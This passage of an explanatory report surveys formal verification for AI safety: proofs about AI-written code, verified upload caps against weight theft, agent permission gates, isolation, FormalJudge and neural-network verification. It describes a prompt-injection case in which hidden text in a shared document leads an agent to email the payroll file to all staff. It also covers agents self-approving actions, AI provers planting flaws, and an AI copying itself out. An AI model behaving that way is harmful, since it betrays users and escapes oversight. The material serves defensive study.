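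When AI writes the code as well, the proof still covers every input, but the AI can choose any program that meets the specification. For example, the theorem for Claude's rewrite of the compression library zlib requires only that decompressing compressed data returns the original, so two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that the rewrite also passed zlib's test suite, which is better evidence that it compresses data. The theorem also doesn't cover files the compressor didn't produce, such as damaged or malicious ones. *Who watches the watchers* reports that fuzzing the verified library found inputs that crashed it and a memory bug in the Lean runtime (the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need), neither of which contradicted the theorem.

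Comparator's documentation warns of the same problem in mathematics. Suppose the prover must supply an answer A and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when A does. The challenge's author wanted "true" or "false", but the prover can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Reservoir therefore tells users to have a person or another system review any definition the prover fills in.

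If AI writes the specification as well as the program and the proof, the checker confirms only that the three are consistent with one another. It would accept a specification so weak that every program meets it. People can recover the stronger guarantee by reading and approving the specification before the prover starts, as they did for AlphaProof Code, but the guarantee then depends on whether they catch the specification's errors.

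Who writes the code also affects how much damage a kernel bug could do. If people wrote it, a false proof hides only flaws that were already there, and testing may still find them. If the prover also wrote the code, it could plant a flaw and use the kernel bug to certify that the flaw does not exist. Checking proofs with several kernels is therefore most worthwhile for AI-written code. With those precautions, a prover's honesty matters very little to whether an accepted Lean theorem is true, but it still matters a great deal to any program behaviour the theorem doesn't cover.

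## Properties of the software around an AI model that can be proved

The fourth premise in the case for AI provers is that people can state the properties that matter for safety. They often can for the ordinary code around a model, because rules about which files an agent may open or which machines it may contact are easy to write as formulas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly proposed formal verification for AI-written code, containment measures and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools), but acknowledged that no method could yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

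A proof about the surrounding code can treat the model's output as arbitrary, like the x in clamp. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on a model that another company can change without notice, which undermines evidence gathered about the old version. A theorem that holds for every possible output still holds after the model changes.

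### Invariants, and a cap on uploads

Written as a formula, with s₀ for the program's starting state and s → s′ for a single step, an invariant I satisfies

I(s₀), and if I(s) and s → s′, then I(s′).

Invariants can help protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, proposes verified network equipment that limits how much data a machine or an AI agent can upload.

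Suppose that all traffic from the servers holding the weights passes through one gateway, which keeps a count, *sent*, of the bytes it has let out today. It forwards a packet of *n* bytes only if *sent* + *n* ≤ *cap*, and then adds *n* to the count. The invariant *sent* ≤ *cap* holds at the start of each day, when *sent* is 0, and the check ensures that every forwarded packet preserves it. If the weights take up a terabyte even when compressed, and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out takes at least 100 days, which gives the company time to notice.

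The proof is short, but it assumes that the sum cannot wrap around, a reboot does not reset the count, and no other cable leads out of the building. The cap must also leave room for replies to customers, so a busy public service would need a much higher cap than an internal research cluster. Gekker and colleagues present verified upload limits as a project for someone to take on.

### Refinement, permission engines and audit logs

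Refinement means that code behaves only as an abstract model allows. If Traces(C) is the set of all sequences of visible events that the code C can produce, and Traces(A) is the set that the model A permits, then C refines A when

Traces(C) ⊆ Traces(A).

Any rule that every permitted sequence obeys then also holds for the code, so people can examine a short model instead of a long program. The seL4 proof connects the kernel's C code to its abstract specification this way.

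Permission checks are a good fit for refinement because the abstract model is short: allow a request if some "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. The closest real example is Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, which Amazon's AgentCore service uses to decide which tools an agent may call. Cedar's developers wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved that it denies a request unless a permit rule applies, and that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. The engine that customers use is written separately in Rust. The developers test whether it matches the Lean model by running huge numbers of random requests through both, but they have not proved that it does.

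For an audit log, the abstract model is a list that only grows. The real log is on a disk, and power may fail halfway through a write, so refinement requires that the log still contain every confirmed entry after a restart. The machine model therefore has to describe power failures, as the one for the xv6 kernel does. The program must also record each action before carrying it out, which preserves the invariant that every executed action is in the log. Gekker and colleagues include verified logging among their proposed projects.

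Refinement alone allows some useless programs. For example, a permission engine that never answers produces no forbidden sequence of events. To rule this out, developers must also prove that the engine eventually grants legitimate requests.

Refinement also fails to protect secrets. Suppose the model allows a program to output either 0 or 1 at each step. A program that outputs a secret key bit by bit would then satisfy the model.

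### Noninterference between customers

Noninterference means that secret inputs do not change what an outsider sees. Let P be a program with secret input h and public input l, and let view(P(h, l)) be everything the outsider can observe. Then for all h₁, h₂ and l,

view(P(h₁, l)) = view(P(h₂, l)).

The formula compares two runs, so watching a single run can't establish whether it holds.

For example, suppose two customers, A and B, send prompts to a model on the same GPU. A's prompts are the secret input, B's prompts are the public input, and the replies B receives are the view. If the server reuses a block of GPU memory without clearing it, some of A's text may end up in B's reply. Two runs in which A sent different prompts would then look different to B, and the proof would fail at the step where the server reuses the memory.

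Whether the property holds depends on what B's view includes. If the server processes both customers' prompts together, B may have to wait longer when A sends a long one. A proof about only the text of the replies does not cover this delay. If the view includes response times, the property is false for almost any shared server. The seL4 developers proved noninterference for their kernel, but that proof also leaves out timing.

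Noninterference is also too strict for model weights, because the replies have to depend on them. A more realistic goal is to prove that the weights affect what outsiders see only through the text of the replies, and then to calculate how much information that text can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so sending out a terabyte of weights would take at least 480 billion tokens. However, attackers may not need an exact copy. Gekker and colleagues warn that they can train another model to imitate the replies, and a proof about the server's code cannot rule that out.

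### Isolating the machine an agent runs on

Isolation combines these properties. An agent's machine should be unable to change memory outside its own region (an invariant) or obtain information about what neighbouring machines are doing (noninterference). seL4 is one example of verified isolation. Another is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon announced in December 2025 and which keeps virtual machines apart on its newest Arm servers. Amazon's engineers verify it in Isabelle. Both examples run on ordinary processors, while large models run mostly on GPUs and similar chips.

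The Keystone project aims to fill part of this gap. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes it as an ARIA-funded collaboration involving Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build language-model serving software with machine-checked guarantees. The paper names two risks, denial of service and isolation failures between customers on the same GPU. The project has only recently begun.

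Other plans concern data centres and the connections between machines:

- RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design with few features and formal methods for the most critical components. RAND believes that organisations could build such centres today, but they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software would at least spare the operators from repairing proofs after every update.
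- Gekker and colleagues describe a tamper-resistant hardware module that stores the weights and runs the model behind a minimal interface. They want engineers to design it for formal verification from the start, and expect it to be several years from production.
- Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt with Math, Inc. to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel. These lines set up connections in WireGuard, a protocol that encrypts traffic between computers. The goal is to prove that the code follows the protocol and is memory-safe.

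The case for such work is that attackers need only one bug that the defenders missed. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* cites Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models to look for the bugs that remain. Galois sells verification, so it has an interest in this argument, but attackers do have this advantage, and a proof of isolation would rule out whole classes of bugs at once.

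Companies that run AI agents on their own machines have an easier task than cloud providers. Gekker and colleagues note that such a company needs less protection from the data centre's operator, so the network can inspect all traffic, which a cloud provider's customers would not accept.

According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), formal evidence depends on a property, a model, assumptions, and a match between the verified object and the deployed system. For isolation, the match may be the easiest to lose, since an engineer can break it by opening one port in a firewall. Gekker and colleagues suggest that operators write down the result they want, such as "agent A can communicate with agent B but not agent C". A tool would then work out the network settings, and a proof would establish that the settings have that result.

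### SampCert, a finished proof about privacy

Privacy software offers a completed example. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε were 0, this would be noninterference for each person's record, and the results would be useless because no record could affect them. A small positive ε lets each record affect the results slightly.

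Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of patients with some illness. It first adds discrete Laplace noise to the true count c, which means adding a random whole number x chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). The probability of publishing y is then proportional to e^(−ε|y − c|). Removing one patient changes c by at most 1, so the exponent changes by at most ε and the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65, so an observer can learn little from the published number about whether any particular patient was ill.

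The mathematics is simple, but programs have often implemented it incorrectly. Many used floating-point numbers for the noise. Because these numbers have gaps between them, some results were possible with only one of the two datasets, and an observer who saw such a result could tell which dataset the program had used. Lean cites an attack by Ilya Mironov on this weakness, and adds that bugs in random number generation have destroyed privacy guarantees in real systems.

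SampCert, which Jean-Baptiste Tristan developed with colleagues, avoids the problem by using whole numbers. It contains programs that draw discrete Laplace and Gaussian noise, and more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof about them. The verification was easier because the proofs use Fourier analysis that mathematicians had added to Lean's mathematics library for other reasons. Amazon uses SampCert in AWS Clean Rooms, a service that lets companies analyse their combined data without showing each other the raw records. SampCert draws discrete Gaussian noise more than twice as fast as diffprivlib, a widely used unverified library.

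The trusted base includes a custom tool that translates the Lean program into the code Amazon runs, but not Lean's compiler, because the code never passes through it. The proofs also assume a source of truly random bits.

Even with a correct sampler, an operator can choose a large ε or answer too many questions. Twenty answers with ε = 0.5 each can add up to ε = 10, which permits a factor of about 22,000. The same limitations would apply if a company used SampCert to train an AI model privately by adding noise to each training step. The company would also need to prove that its code limits the influence of each training example before adding the noise and adds up the total ε correctly.

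### Code that trains and runs the network

During training, software works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For a layer y = Wx, if v is the gradient of the error with respect to y, then the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀv, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. If a programmer forgot the swap for a square matrix, the program would run without an error message, but the network would learn badly.

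*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, a book with accompanying code, rules out such mistakes in its formulas by proving in Lean that the gradient for each type of layer, including convolution and self-attention, is the exact derivative. A program generates the code that the GPU runs, which makes copying errors less likely, but the book describes this as a different kind of certainty from a proof. The compiler that turns the generated code into GPU instructions must also be trusted.

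Exact derivatives are facts about real numbers, whereas GPUs round. The softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, shows why this matters:

pᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

Subtracting the largest score from every xᵢ first does not change the result in real arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, e^100 is too large to represent and becomes infinity. Given two scores of 100, the plain formula divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value, while the version with subtraction correctly returns 0.5 for each. A proof that the two formulas are equal over the real numbers would not show that both programs work. A useful theorem about a fast GPU program therefore has to bound how far its result may differ from the ideal one.

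Compilers for machine learning also rewrite calculations to make them faster, and each rewrite rule should preserve the result. TensorRight, a verification system published in 2025, used an SMT solver to automatically prove 115 of 175 rules taken from XLA, a compiler that Google developed. The proofs cover arrays of any size and number of dimensions. Similar tools will be more useful as AI systems write more of the optimized code. Gekker and colleagues suggest verifying that an AI's rewritten program behaves like the original, so that a faster version cannot introduce a security flaw.

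Correct numerical code makes training do what its designers specified. It doesn't guarantee that the objective is good or that the trained network will behave well.

### A permission check, proved step by step

The rule for this example is that every action an agent executes must fall within a grant that a user issued earlier and has not revoked. A trace is the list of events so far, e₁, e₂, …, and each grant has its own number, so nobody can issue the same one twice. The specification is:

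> Whenever eᵢ = execute(a), there are a grant g and an earlier event eⱼ = issue(g) such that a is in scope(g), and no event between eⱼ and eᵢ is revoke(g).

This program, which I'll call the gate, sits between the agent and its tools:

```
active := empty set

when the user issues g:     add g to active
when the user revokes g:    remove g from active
when the agent requests a:
    if some g in active has a in scope(g) then execute a
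    else refuse
```

The invariant is that every grant in active appears in the trace as issued and not revoked since. The proof checks the start and each kind of step:

- At the start, active is empty, so there is nothing to check.
- When the user issues g, the gate adds a grant that the trace now shows as issued. The other grants are unaffected.
- When the user revokes g, the gate removes it, and the remaining grants are still unrevoked.
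- When the agent makes a request, active does not change, whether the gate executes the action or refuses.

The gate executes a only if some g in active covers it, and by the invariant the user issued g earlier and has not revoked it, so the specification holds. The proof uses no facts about the agent, so it holds whatever the model outputs, including attempts to get around the gate.

A real gate might check a request and execute it a moment later. If the user revoked the grant in between, the gate would execute an action that no grant permits. Attempting a proof would expose this, because the proof would need a new invariant, "every approved action is still covered", and revoking a grant can break it. The programmer could fix the problem by making the gate check again at the moment of execution, or by making revocation wait until approved actions have finished.

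The theorem also assumes that all the agent's actions go through the gate and that only the user can issue grants. An agent that controls the user's web browser might be able to click "approve" itself.

### A harmful action that satisfies the rule

Suppose a user asks an agent to circulate the minutes of a meeting. The user grants it permission to read the shared drive and to email anyone in the company. One document on the drive contains hidden text telling AI agents to send the payroll file to all staff, and the agent does so. The trace is:

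1. issue(read the shared drive)
2. issue(email anyone in the company)
3. execute(read the minutes)
4. execute(read the payroll file)
5. execute(email the payroll file to all staff)

Everyone now knows everyone else's salary, even though the proof is valid and the gate worked as designed. Every action falls within an unrevoked grant, so the specification holds.

Narrower grants would have prevented this. If the user had allowed the agent to read only the minutes and to email only the people at the meeting, the gate would have blocked steps 4 and 5. But someone has to write those grants or approve each action, and Gekker and colleagues warn that tired reviewers will approve requests without reading them. They recommend giving each agent a temporary identity with permissions for a single task, instead of all the user's rights. Here, the gate would revoke both grants as soon as the agent had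 sent the minutes.

Another defence is to control where information goes. The gate cannot track how the model uses what it reads, so it can treat everything the agent writes as affected by everything the agent has read. It keeps a set of labels for the agent, adds "payroll" when the agent opens the payroll file, and from then on blocks any message to people not cleared for that label. Engineers could prove that no payroll data reaches those people through the gate. The drawback is that the gate also blocks messages unrelated to payroll, such as a lunch invitation to the staff.

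Even together, the two defences do not prevent all harm. The agent could send false minutes to the right people, or an insulting message that contains no secrets. To rule these out, the specification would have to define which messages the user would be happy to send, and nobody knows how to write that as a formula.

### FormalJudge and the facts behind a verdict

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, try to extend formal checks to instructions written in ordinary language. Companies often use one language model to judge whether another has behaved properly, but the judge can miss details or fall for a persuasive lie. FormalJudge splits the task into four steps:

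1. A language model breaks the user's instruction down into small questions about what the agent did.
2. Ordinary code answers the questions that it can settle from structured data, such as prices and dates, and a language model answers the rest.
3. The system writes the answers and the rules that connect them in Dafny.
4. The solver Z3 decides whether the answers satisfy all the rules.

In one example, the user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the "hotel must start on arrival day". The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. FormalJudge confirms that the $750 total is within the budget, but finds that the hotel booking starts the day before the flight arrives, so it rejects the trip.

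The formal rule in this example requires check-in on or after the arrival date. A hotel booking from 17 March would satisfy that rule but leave the traveller without a room for the first night. The solver would accept the trip because it checks only the formal rule, which does not match the instruction.

The researchers tested FormalJudge on the behaviour of seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table gives the accuracy of three methods, averaged over the seven agents:

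| Benchmark | Plain judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench (following users' constraints) | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers (invented results) | 65% | 75% | 94% |

The gains are large, but "accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of three language models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. Zhou and colleagues object to using unreliable systems to supervise other unreliable systems, but their own measure of success depends on such systems.

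Formal proof also probably doesn't explain the improvement. FormalJudge usually gives the solver fixed values from one episode, and Python can confirm that 750 ≤ 800 just as well. The paper argues that Dafny proves properties for all inputs, whereas a Python script checks only specific cases, but this difference doesn't matter when the values are fixed. Breaking the task into small questions probably helps more than the solver does.

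The solver's verdict is only as reliable as the facts it receives. Small error rates compound, as they do for the obligations in a repository. If each of 20 independent facts is 99% likely to be right, all 20 will be right only 82% of the time. A convincing fake file could also mislead the model that extracts the facts, even though the solver never reads the file. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most remaining errors come from breaking down the instruction and extracting the facts, and that formal verification alone cannot fix them.

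The researchers also gave agents FormalJudge's objections as feedback. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's score on Agent-SafetyBench rose from 70.7% to 99.8%. The feedback helped the agent satisfy the checks, but how much safer it made the agent depends on how well the checks capture safety. An agent that sees the exact rules can also learn what they don't cover.

The permission gate avoids most of these difficulties because its grants and requests are already structured data, so it needs no language model to establish the facts. But it can only enforce rules about such data, while FormalJudge can try to detect whether an agent invented a result.

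### How security experts rank formal verification

Gekker and colleagues held a workshop at which 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated possible AI security projects. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance in the published list, and permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third. Formal verification was tenth of 68 before the researchers merged two overlapping projects ranked above it.

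Formal verification scored an average of 35.2 after the researchers converted the experts' ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. With at most 14 raters, only one combination of ratings gives that average: three experts chose 5, five chose 4 and two chose 3. They disagreed less than experts did about the average project.

The experts were rating something narrower than the published title suggests. In the workshop's description, the topic was provably preventing an unaligned AI from taking specific actions, such as copying itself out of its developer's systems. That is closer to the upload cap and the permission gate than to verified numerical code.

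Formal verification scored 0.03 on cost-effectiveness, one of the lowest of the 20 scores the researchers published. They divided importance by the product of the estimated effort and one more than the number of existing projects. This product was more than 1,000 for formal verification, compared with about 4 for the top-ranked project, an online collection of security resources.

The agenda came out in July 2026, before the proofs about the open-source libraries and Signal, so the estimate of effort may already be too high. The agenda suggests that AI coding agents could make verification practical for much of the infrastructure around AI. One of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents and could profit from this recommendation, though the ranking came from the workshop's scores.

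## What can be proved about a neural network itself

The proofs in the previous section hold whatever the model outputs, so they can't show that the model behaves well. Showing that requires a theorem about the network itself, which is a function built from additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear operations. So far, researchers have mostly proved narrow properties of small networks, and many of the statements they tried to prove turned out to be false.

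### Local robustness

The most studied property concerns classifiers, such as networks that label photos. An attacker can often change a photo so slightly that nobody notices, yet the network gives it a different label. Local robustness rules this out around one photo. If x is the list of the photo's colour values and class(x) is the network's label, the network is robust at x with radius ε when

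> for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, class(x′) = class(x).

With ε = 8/255, each colour value may move up or down by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A photo of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so as many as 17^3072, or about 10^3780, photos lie within that distance of it.

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. To prove robustness, a verifier has to show that the chosen class's score stays above every other score for all of these photos. It therefore needs a lower bound on the difference between the chosen class's score and each of the others.

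Robustness is easy to state but doesn't guarantee much. A network that labels every photo "cat" is robust everywhere. And a proof of robustness for one photo doesn't cover the next one the camera takes.

### Bounding the output of a small network

Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Here is a very small network with one input:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

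The simplest way to bound f is to pass intervals through the network. Since x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so does ReLU(x + 1). ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Their difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so f lies in [−1, 2].

That is true but too loose, since the real range is [0, 1]. The upper bound of 2 would need x = 1 in the first term and x ≤ 0 in the second, but both terms contain the same x. Splitting the input at 0, where the second ReLU switches on, gives the exact range:

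- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and f(x) = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x ≥ 0, then f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1.

The verifier has to track the formulas as well as split into cases. With plain intervals, the second case would give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2], because the two x's wouldn't cancel.

Better methods keep this dependence without splitting. One uses zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points you can reach from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. In this example, a standard zonotope method narrows the range to [0, 1.5]. Another method puts a straight line above and below each ReLU. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between x and (x + 1)/2, so f(x) is at most (x + 1) − x = 1 and at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never negative. Here the lines give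 the exact range, [0, 1], but in larger networks they usually give a range wider than the true one, and the verifier has to split as well.

### Why the number of cases can explode

Each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2^n cases. The networks in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, have 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these cases individually, because many ReLUs have inputs that keep the same sign throughout a small neighbourhood, and a single bound can settle many cases.

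However, probably no method can avoid the explosion for every network, because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT. This is the famously hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. If a network adds up these terms for all the clauses, the total is 0 exactly when every clause holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

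A verifier that could always quickly decide whether some input makes both totals 0 could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, which most computer scientists believe no program can do. Guy Katz and colleagues published this kind of hardness result in 2017. It also limits AI provers, because some true statements about ReLU networks probably have no short proof. If they all did, every true claim that a list of clauses is unsatisfiable would have one too, and most experts doubt that.

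This result covers the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition gives each verifier a network, a property and a time limit, usually of a few minutes or less. The verifier has to prove the property or find a counterexample. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a GPU to compute linear bounds, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits cases where the bounds are still too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from a single benchmark with very small networks.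 α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the rest.

The table shows its results on six of the benchmarks:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Labelling photos, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
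| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Labelling photos (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Labelling photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The real gap is wider, because some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. Language models are transformers, and the photo-labelling transformers in the table have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the problems for these transformers, and a trillion-parameter model is about 13 million times as large as the largest of them.

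Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT's proofs may all be right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

The verifiers are also less trustworthy than a proof assistant. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN was one of the eight, with a single failure. An incorrect "proved" result can be detected only if someone already knows the answer or another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check.

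*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides part of what this would need. An outside verifier searches for the bounds, and Lean checks them against a formal definition of the network. The definition matters because converting a network between file formats can change what it computes, so that a proof applies to a slightly different network from the one in use. Rounding can cause a similar mismatch. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this by verifying the C code that runs networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

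AI has already helped to build a strong verifier. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers found no wrong answers. AI wrote the program that searches for proofs rather than the proofs themselves. This may be more useful than writing individual proofs, since a good verifier can be used on thousands of networks.

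### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can verify a network without an explanation of why the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. It proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very simple one-layer transformers whose task was to output the largest of K numbers.

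Suppose that K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Running the model on all 64⁴ lists proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 17 million runs. Now suppose a researcher discovers that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. The researcher can then prove a lower bound on accuracy by checking how much more attention the model gives the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs, and whether it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. This takes far less work, but the bound is usually lower than the true accuracy.

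*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program uses the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works to compute a worst-case bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a high bound with little computation. Because a bad explanation can make the bound useless but not false, the explanation could safely come from an untrusted AI.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. The main difficulty was what they call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, and the proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is left. For example, 100 unexplained terms, each at most 0.01 in size, could add up to 1. If their signs were random, the total would typically be around 0.1, but the proof still has to allow for 1. They suggest settling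 for estimates of typical behaviour, which would no longer be guarantees.

### Certificates for parts of GPT-2

In 2026, two groups proved facts about parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their proofs are about the model's internal workings and don't show that its answers are accurate.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on the others. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) that detect repeated names. On 60 test sentences, both heads usually attended to the expected word. Zhang and colleagues then tried to prove that tiny changes to the numbers representing the words would not shift each head's focus. They succeeded in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other.

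The certificates reveal a difference that did not show up when looking at single sentences. But even the larger changes tested, of 0.001 to 0.002, were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates cover no other text that a user could type. For deeper layers, the method also relies on error estimates from sampling, so those results are weaker than proofs.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) allowed larger changes, such as replacing words with synonyms. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler stand-in for one of its layers, whose active features they can label. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features for the biological meaning of "culture". After a small rewording, the most active features were about workplace culture, so a safety auditor relying on them would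 have let the request through.

Ladner and Althoff proved upper bounds on how far the stand-ins for GPT-2's layers can differ from the real layers. The gaps were large, especially in later layers. Retraining one stand-in cut its bound by about 90%, but at most three of its 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest when the input was reworded.

The researchers used AI to formalise the paper's general theorems in Lean and a conventional network verifier to compute bounds for particular layers. The verifier couldn't handle the whole model, so they treated each layer separately and estimated its possible inputs from samples. To combine these results into a proof about the whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies within the inputs considered for the next, which they could not yet do. At layer 6, for instance, the set of inputs was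 about five times too small.

### When the proof is too long

Scale is the obvious obstacle to proving things about a frontier model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every input, so a practical proof has to use some structure in the inputs or the model.

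One shortcut is to limit how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. But these limits multiply across layers. If each of 50 layers can double a change, the bound for the whole network is 2^50, or about 10^15, which is too large to be useful. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* adds that a strict limit would prevent the model from focusing sharply on particular tokens, which many tasks require.

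A better AI prover could help most here, by writing faster verifiers, as with vibecheck, or by searching the weights for explanations that shorten a proof. Very long proofs are also no longer hopeless, as the 180 million lines of Rocq for the open-source libraries showed. But when a prover works on code, it can use the structure that programmers deliberately put there. Some of a network's behaviour may depend on billions of small weights with no simpler explanation, and then even an excellent prover may have no such structure to use.

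### When the statement is false

Often the property simply doesn't hold. One of the competition's benchmarks draws on networks that researchers had trained specifically to be provably robust. Before the competition, they ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test photos per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. These are the results for two of the networks, which label small photos from a collection called CIFAR-10:

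| Result | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, robustness proved | 66.0% | 35.5% |
| Right label, counterexample found | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| Verifier ran out of time | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Wrong label even without an attack | 16.5% | 42.8% |

The second row is the remainder after subtracting the other three, assuming the verifier ran out of time only on correctly labelled photos. At the larger radius, a perfect prover could raise the share of provably robust photos only from 35.5% to 36.8%. The training also lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 photos, from well over 90% for ordinary networks to 57% for this one.

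For the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 cases and found counterexamples in 36. Language models are fragile too. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token 21% of the time, although some of those changes may have been appropriate, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. People might want to prove that no prompt can make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. Even if someone defined this precisely, it would probably be false of today's models, since people keep finding prompts that get around their training.

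If a statement about a network is false, a better prover can't prove it but can find counterexamples sooner, and developers can train the network on them. Whether this training eventually makes the statement true depends on the method. Developers can also choose a weaker statement to prove, such as a lower bound on accuracy over a fixed set of inputs. That would give little assurance against an attacker, who can look for inputs on which the network fails.

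### When nobody has defined the property

The competition's sentence-classification benchmark is the one most closely related to honesty. Part of it concerns whether a chatbot admits to being a machine when someone asks. One model turns the user's sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies whether the sentence is that kind of question. The designers reworded each question in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. The verification task is to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

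A proof would show that the small network recognises the question, but not that the chatbot answers it truthfully. It also wouldn't cover a rewording that falls outside the box. The designers suggest using such networks as filters for larger systems. This is sensible, but it doesn't require a definition of honesty.

A theorem about honesty might state that, for every prompt, what the model asserts matches what it believes. Writing this as a formula would require a function that computes the model's beliefs from its weights and internal activity, and nobody has defined one. Harmful intent raises the same difficulty, because an identical output can be part of a harmful plan or an innocent one.

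Interpretability might offer a substitute, but one that could miss some unsafe behaviour. If researchers found a feature that is active when a model deceives people, they could try to prove that it stays below some threshold for every prompt. But the theorem could be true of a model that deceives people in a way the feature doesn't detect. Ladner and Althoff warn that even a faithful stand-in may have no feature for some unsafe behaviour.

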